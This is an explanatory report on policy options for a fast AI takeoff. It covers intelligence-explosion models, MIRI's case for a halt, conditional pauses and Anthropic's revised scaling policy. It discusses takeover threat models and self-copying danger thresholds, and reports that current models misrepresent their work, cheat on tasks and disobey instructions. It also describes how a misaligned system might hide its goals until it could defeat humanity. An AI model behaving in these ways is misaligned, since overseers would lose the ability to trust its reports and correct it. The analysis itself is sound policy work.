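# Policy options for a fast AI takeoff other than halting development

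## What a fast takeoff is and how much time it would leave

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match people at intellectual work to systems that far surpass them. If it took decades, governments could see what went wrong and then legislate, as they have with most technologies. A fast takeoff would take months or less, while public policy normally takes years. The mechanism researchers usually propose is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months.

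Some people who take the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously conclude that only a halt to the development of more capable AI would help. Others propose measures short of a halt, such as stopping at agreed danger thresholds, strengthening governments' ability to monitor and act, passing rules that slow research, making agreements between rival states, or preparing society for the shock. How promising these options look depends heavily on how much time a takeoff would leave.

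Speed itself is a danger because many defences move at a human pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue, for example, that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. They also expect humans to know less about what happens inside AI research as they do less of it, and worry that one company or state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) adds that bigger jumps from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems.

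### How fast counts as fast

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the mid-1960s. He wrote that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". He gave no timetable for this process.

Later writers did give timetables, which range from minutes to months. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes two of the best known before arguing against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote that a fast takeoff occurs over an interval such as "minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less". Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures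 from OpenAI and Anthropic, set a much lower threshold, requiring only an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Bostrom timed the whole transition to superintelligence, whereas Chan and colleagues compare the pace of progress with today's and leave the end point open. Luuk calls anything that takes months "slow", so a six-month intelligence explosion would be slow by that standard but fast by another paper's. Economists use a stricter definition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which Ord notes probably nobody in the field expects to happen literally. Their weaker term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, is more useful. It means that AI systems alone can keep progress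 speeding up, with no additional people or chips.

For policy, how long a takeoff lasts matters more than what it is called. If it lasted days, only safeguards already running would help. If it lasted several months, a government could at least use its existing powers, though it would struggle to create new ones. From here on, "fast takeoff" means the months-long version, which most current research tries to model.

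### The software feedback loop

Better AI could come from better chips or from better software. AI can help with both, but new chips depend on factories that take years to build, while a developer can put a software improvement to work almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed and algorithms, data and code do all the improving. The loop runs like this:

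1. AI systems become able to do the work of an expert AI researcher.
2. The developer runs a very large number of copies on chips it already has.
3. The copies find software improvements, such as cheaper training methods, better training data or faster code.
4. With those improvements the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones, and the work returns to step 3.

The second step estimates the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, which gives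 a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the work, so a better computer sped up only part of the process. As AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the work needed to produce the next one.

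None of this guarantees acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find, which slows progress even as a growing workforce speeds it up. Researchers express this balance as a number called the *returns to research effort*, or r. It is roughly the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper derives the threshold from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

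dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress extra labour buys, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting that into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. Since r is λ divided by β, this is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it fades. (Ord also writes r, but for an exponent in a different equation, so his values don't compare with these.)

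### A worked example

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying exponents, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

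Suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, and each later doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. Progress would then be ten times faster than at the start after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, so within roughly a year and a half of full automation, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

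The acceleration in this example starts gently. The first year and a half brings nine doublings, which would take about 40 months at the present pace. If the doubling times kept shrinking in the same way forever, they would add up to about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite only weeks after the tenfold mark. The equation must break down before then, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

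The λ value of 1.40 is also questionable. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas most models in this literature cap λ at 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the 17 months would become about 23, which would still be too little time for a legislature to act.

The larger uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1 at all. The 90% intervals around Ho and Whitfill's three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the explosion would not sustain itself.

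### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time.

The parameter r is supposed to capture **diminishing returns**. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicate text from training data, which can only be done once. Chan and colleagues read the estimates of r as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. That seems a little strong given the intervals above and what the estimates measure. They come from years when the labs' stock of chips grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed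 to software may have come from hardware, in which case the true r would be lower. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Finally, they measure the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

**Compute** (computing hardware and its use) is the most contested friction. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if millions of AI researchers must queue for the same machines, adding more researchers achieves little. The dispute is over whether labour and compute are *substitutes*, so that careful thought can replace some experiments, or *complements*, so that each is of little use without the other.

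Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this using data on four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and they used the labs' shift from people to chips in response to estimate how well one replaces the other. Economists call this measure the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes and a software-driven explosion looks possible. Below 1, compute caps useful research effort, and an explosion would require new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

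Whitfill and Wu got different answers depending on how they measured compute. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But frontier models keep growing, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

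Neither number is very reliable. There were only 27 observations, one per firm per year. The authors had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it equalled one third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may not measure the same things, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how OpenAI divides its compute. Adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression also changed the answer completely, which counts against the first version, because it should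 have changed nothing if raw compute were the right measure.

Chan and colleagues fairly call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments to large models, and AI systems might get better at it. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, a new algorithm of that kind might go unused until someone built a bigger data centre.

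Data raises a similar worry, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. This method suits AI research fairly well, but it suits biology much less because checking an attempt there takes a slow and noisy experiment.

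**Hard-to-automate tasks** could keep progress limited by the speed of human work even if AI did nearly everything else. Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, is the most direct attempt to quantify this. He objects that the usual models assume enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so that some number of first-year computer science students could match the lead researcher behind OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any labour.

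Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide intervals that extend below 1. In simulations that draw every input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which suggests that the tasks AI can't yet do are less of an obstacle than the intuition about bottlenecks implies. The 49% shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because Tadepalli leaves out the need for experimental compute, which could only lower the figure, and because published estimates of his most important input, the rate of efficiency progress, differ by a factor of ten.

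Ord's paper is about the slow processes in AI development. A frontier training run, for example, can take three months or more, and even a smarter researcher has to wait for it to finish. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the *generation time*, and he proves that it matters more than the size of the gain per cycle. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability cannot go to infinity by any finite date, however large the gains. It can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Most earlier models leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous.

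In Ord's own picture, progress begins at the rate human researchers can sustain and accelerates as automation shortens the loop. It then settles at a much faster but steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and flattens out as AI nears some limit. Developers might keep the loop short by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence of how far this approach could go.

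This offers little comfort because, as Ord points out, even a tenfold speed-up without explosive growth would pack a decade of progress into each year. He does doubt that an explosion is coming, and said in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, that self-improvement "probably won't" ignite one.

Luuk objects that a superintelligent system would still need physical experiments to develop new biotechnology or materials, and intelligence does little to speed up a cell culture. In his simulations, even an agent with perfect judgement about what to try next took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took a hundred times longer. The simulations are highly simplified, and Luuk concedes that purely digital domains would avoid most of this delay, which matters because AI research and hacking are both largely digital.

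### Where automated AI research stands in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues collect the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports AI assistance in nearly all parts of the company, and Google reports it in nearly all work that involves writing code.

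These figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress. The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, still fails some research debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that all this does not yet add up to a self-sustaining loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff credited AI with making them about four times as productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude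 Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the real return is probably lower still.

That puts the loop well short of the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the return was probably rising, so the return per point may be higher for the most recent models. The 15% also rests on rough inputs, including an assumption that research effort triples each year, which the authors adopt partly because they don't know how the labs divide their spending. Chan and colleagues accept the result and expect the gap to narrow.

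Tadepalli's near-even odds are consistent with this, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued. Forecasts of when that might happen vary widely. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and tentatively project that it will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of their co-authors, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, before most of the figures above existed, a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (hardware and software progress combined) would triple by 2029, and a panel of practised forecasters gave 8%.

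### The problem for policy

Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. In the worked example, progress reaches ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation. The systems would be most powerful and least understood in the months that follow, and those months could be over before a legislature finished its hearings. An explosion may never come, or may be slower than this, but a government that waits to find out would have only months to do work that can take years. A measure can therefore help only if it is ready before the period begins, which is the reasoning behind most of what Chan and colleagues propose, or if it makes the period longer.

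## The case that only a halt would help

A halt would prevent a fast takeoff, whereas most safeguards would have to keep up with one. This appeals to people who expect the dangerous period to last only months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has developed the case for a halt in detail. It worked for years on *alignment*, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, and has focused more on policy since 2023. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's.

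### The argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book to stress-test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. It reduces the book's case to four claims: developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, the superintelligence would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final.

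If all four claims are true, building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that governments should halt AI development now. Barrett and colleagues point out that this conclusion requires two more claims, that an international treaty is the best remedy and that states need it immediately. They find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these "far less fully".

A fast takeoff would help to fill the gap. Combining the book with MIRI's policy papers gives roughly this argument:

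1. A superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would probably pursue goals that nobody chose, and could defeat any attempt to stop it.
2. Nobody could undo that failure or try again.
3. Nobody can say beforehand which training run will produce such a system, or one able to build it. The last safe run may look just like the runs before it.
4. In a fast takeoff, the time between the first clear sign of danger and the failure is months or less. Tests can only examine a system that already exists, and regulators need longer than that to write and enforce a rule.
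5. Every measure short of a halt relies on a test that gives the right answer in time, a response to a warning, or a second attempt.

Therefore developers everywhere must stop while there is still a margin of safety, and not restart until the first premise is no longer true.

### Four scenarios, a draft treaty and a public statement

MIRI reaches this conclusion by comparing possible futures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four and rates the risk of four kinds of catastrophe in each. One of these is "lock-in", in which a harmful state of affairs, such as a stable global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

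| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies keep developing AI with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
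| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide, and the Halt is its sustained use. Barnett and Scher divide a halt into an emergency response to any immediate threat, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last decades. They prefer a halt because they think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that the other three futures either involve a race to build it or would not reliably hold it back.

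The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. In the first row, they therefore seem to assume a halt that states have agreed on and can enforce, and they count the difficulty of achieving one separately as a drawback. The four scenarios also leave out a middle option, in which a government strictly licenses frontier training or limits its pace, although Barnett and Scher expect reality to mix their categories.

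Later in 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip), worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems, but the ban would immediately prevent new training runs as large as those for the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which used about four and five times the permitted maximum.

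The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea" but propose because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to escape all monitoring could match the capability of one at the treaty's upper limit today.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has far broader support and much less detail. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories, and Scher and colleagues put the total in the tens of thousands.

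The Statement doesn't say how far short of superintelligence developers should stop, and it doesn't mention takeoff speed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers also cite concerns about job losses, civil liberties and national security, and welcome AI tools that help people. Someone could sign the Statement and still favour years of further development under strict rules, so it is weak evidence of support for MIRI's full position.

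### Which premises depend on speed

The first premise is about how hard alignment is, and its truth doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can read a system's goals from the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights that training produces, or edit those weights to install a chosen goal. Developers also can't reliably stop current models from lying to users, cheating on tasks or helping with forbidden requests.

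This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable. The argument that this unreliability could lead to extinction is more theoretical. It relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to seek it. Barrett and colleagues place the argument in their most uncertain category, where nobody can check either the answer or the reasoning against experience. They also suspect that nobody could fully dismiss all the serious counterarguments.

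MIRI has a fallback argument for readers who find the first premise too strong. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues say that even 10% is unacceptable, and by the standards of nuclear safety it plainly is. But a measure that halves a 10% risk helps a great deal, so at that level of risk the case for a halt has to rest on comparing its drawbacks and chances of success with those of other measures.

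**Irreversibility** doesn't depend on speed either, since extinction is final whether the takeoff lasted a month or twenty years. A slower takeoff would probably allow more failures that people could survive and learn from, unless capable systems hid their misalignment until they could defeat humanity, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

The third premise, that nobody can identify the last safe run, also holds at any speed, but overshooting is more dangerous in a fast takeoff. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, going one step too far may be survivable. For such unfamiliar systems, Barrett and colleagues recommend building understanding through iterative development or gradual deployment. Supporters of a halt would answer that this works only while the steps stay small, and an intelligence explosion would make them large.

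Only the fourth premise is purely about speed, and it is uncertain. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion only about half the time. But MIRI doesn't rely on a takeoff of months, since Barnett and Scher assume only that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, "and potentially much faster".

When Scher and colleagues explain why governments shouldn't wait and pause later, two of their reasons have little to do with speed:

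- Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as further training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.
- AI chips will keep spreading, and states may build secret facilities, so verification gets harder every year.

A slow takeoff could make the second problem worse, because chips could spread for longer before anyone was alarmed enough to act.

The fifth premise is the weakest. It is true of measures that wait for the takeoff to begin, but some lesser measures would act before it. A regulator could forbid each large training run until the developer showed that it was safe. Scher and colleagues object to relying on regulation because regulators, like companies, don't know how to align advanced AI. That's true, but a regulator can reject an inadequate safety argument without knowing how to build a safe system. The rule would let any project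 that met the standard continue, and would amount to a halt only if none could meet it. Pacing rules would instead stretch out the takeoff so that the fourth premise no longer held.

The speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment support different parts of the case. If alignment is hard and the takeoff is slow, the world may still need a long halt, but it could gather more evidence before starting one. If alignment is easy, a fast takeoff would still bring dangers such as misuse and concentrated power, but extinction by misaligned AI would no longer be the reason to stop. The claim that only an early halt would help holds only if the takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and lesser rules would fail even if they were in force beforehand.

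### Objections to a halt

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control, which some critics of a halt reject. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he supports *capability restraint*, his term for any deliberate slowing or stopping of AI development for safety, and then examines how it could fail or do harm.

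One objection to a halt is that nobody would agree to it or be able to enforce it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will didn't exist when they wrote, and they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Carlsmith replies that political will could change quickly once AI begins to transform daily life. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. He also argues that rival states may have more reason to cooperate than people usually assume.

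Even willing states would have to agree on what to forbid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous system, so they set a low limit that the parties can revise. Research is harder to restrict because it doesn't require a conspicuous data center. Scher and colleagues think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could monitor it, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

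Carlsmith is less confident. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate during a halt, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with the level the leader had reached before the halt in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He notes that progress would probably slow during a real halt because fewer people would be working on algorithms, with fewer chips, though automated research could speed it up.

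Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which states banned a dangerous technology. Carlsmith points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite the ban, which had no effective means of verification. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in its control of compute for at least a few years, but doubts that it could maintain this for decades, which is how long MIRI thinks alignment may take.

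**Nobody has said clearly when development could resume.** MIRI and the Statement give conditions, but no test for deciding when they have been met. The draft treaty suggests several, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that society might never lift a ban, as may prove true of existing restrictions concerning human genomes.

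Carlsmith thinks restarting development after a halt could be especially hard between rival countries. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that keeps its secrets. An international body would probably employ people from competing states, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China. Any leaked advances could speed up secret projects and shorten the halt. He prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a real prospect of approval. Supporters of a simple ban can answer that stopping everything first may be easier to negotiate, and Carlsmith accepts that this might be worth doing if the danger were extreme.

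If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people would die because of a delay. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and finds that delays of more than a few years generally aren't worthwhile, even when the initial risk is very high. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly it reduces the risk.

About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, each year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

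A fifty-year halt that lowered the risk from 90% to 10% would reduce it by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year and pass comfortably. A halt during which alignment research stalled would fail, and Barnett and Scher warn that progress may be neither quick nor predictable. The value of a halt therefore depends heavily on what researchers are allowed to do during it. Carlsmith wants them to keep studying real AI systems and to use AI in that work. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence until people can solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects that enhancement would take more than a decade if it relied on changing biological brains.

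Carlsmith's most prominent worry about a halt doing net harm is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about domestic regulation, since the US aviation regulator, for example, can approve aircraft without building or owning any. No such neutral body exists between states, so enforcement may drift towards a single international AI project or one militarily dominant country. Finding every hidden research effort could also require frightening levels of surveillance. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian states.

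Scher and colleagues reply that the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence. They would limit abuse of the treaty through multilateral control and narrowly defined powers. The comparison is fair if the company's superintelligence obeys those people, which MIRI thinks unlikely. It also seems inconsistent with the earlier ratings, in which a halt and the Light-Touch world have the same medium risk of lock-in.

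### What a halt itself requires

These objections are stronger against a halt of several decades than against the ability to call one. Carlsmith calls developing that ability "building the brakes", which means gaining the option to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Barnett and Scher's main request is also that humanity "preserve the option to halt", because they don't expect agreement on using it yet.

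A government can't halt AI development just by deciding to. To stop a training run, it has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and an official needs the legal power to give the order. Other states need some way to check that the order was carried out. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to answer it.

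Even on MIRI's own account, therefore, governments have options between a halt and doing nothing. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that states could take without first agreeing to stop. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for starting early because governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. He warns that they may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, and recommends measures that would demand relatively little today and keep a halt possible.

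## Stopping only when a danger threshold is crossed

A government able to stop AI development would still have to decide when. MIRI favors stopping as soon as enough states agree, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will be the last safe one. Under a *conditional pause*, developers continue for now but promise, or are required by law, to stop if their systems gain a dangerous capability specified in advance, and to restart only once they can show that it is safe.

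Such a rule has five parts:

- The **threshold** is the dangerous capability. One example is a system's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help.
- The **test** shows whether a system has that capability. Evaluators might split self-copying into subtasks and count how many the system completes.
- The **margin for error** puts the stopping point short of the real danger, because tests are imprecise and development continues between them. Developers might have to stop at 80% of the subtasks.
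- The **duty to stop** settles who must stop, and whether that covers training, the company's own use of the system, or only public release.
- The **condition for resuming** is usually evidence that safeguards would prevent the harm even though the system has the capability.

### The idea in 2023

In 2023 some campaigners wanted an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Supporters of a conditional pause thought their version would be easier to agree on, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree not to build a system that tests had shown to be very dangerous. Supporters also argued that a later pause would be more useful because researchers would have more capable systems to study. That argument depends on when researchers gain useful safety knowledge.

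Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, supported this approach more reluctantly. In *We're Not Ready* (2023) he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built very powerful AI soon, and wrote that if everyone shared his views the world would pause at once. But he feared that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause. One country might stop while others continued, or a ban might cover large training runs while algorithms and chips kept improving, so that progress would jump when the ban ended.

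Karnofsky therefore backed *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company commits to pausing if its safety measures fall behind its models. He hoped these policies would establish that some conditions justify a pause, and give regulators a first draft to improve on. He also wrote that regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

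Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. An early comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that companies had set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

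### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's first policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outpace safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If one company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the pledge before ever having to stop in those conditions.

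Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model, which it defines roughly as one that could replace its whole research staff or that marks a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. In a close race with less careful rivals, which is probably the most dangerous setting for a fast takeoff, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

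Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Before 2026 the company started from strict requirements that it could loosen, but now it starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It hasn't lowered any safeguards already in place, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally.

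Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic gave the impression that it had committed itself to stopping. One critic commenting on that post recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably than they did at first, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

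A pledge to stop also gives a company a reason to avoid concluding that it has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the change, and Anthropic's handling of automated research shows how much room for judgement the old policy left. That policy required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with misalignment risks if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

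The new threshold is the same one that makes a model "highly capable". Anthropic has revised the threshold's definition twice since February and says it has been difficult to apply. A takeoff would probably be under way by the time anyone measured a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the crossing of the threshold is a poor time to start preparing safeguards.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

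OpenAI applied its own threshold in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

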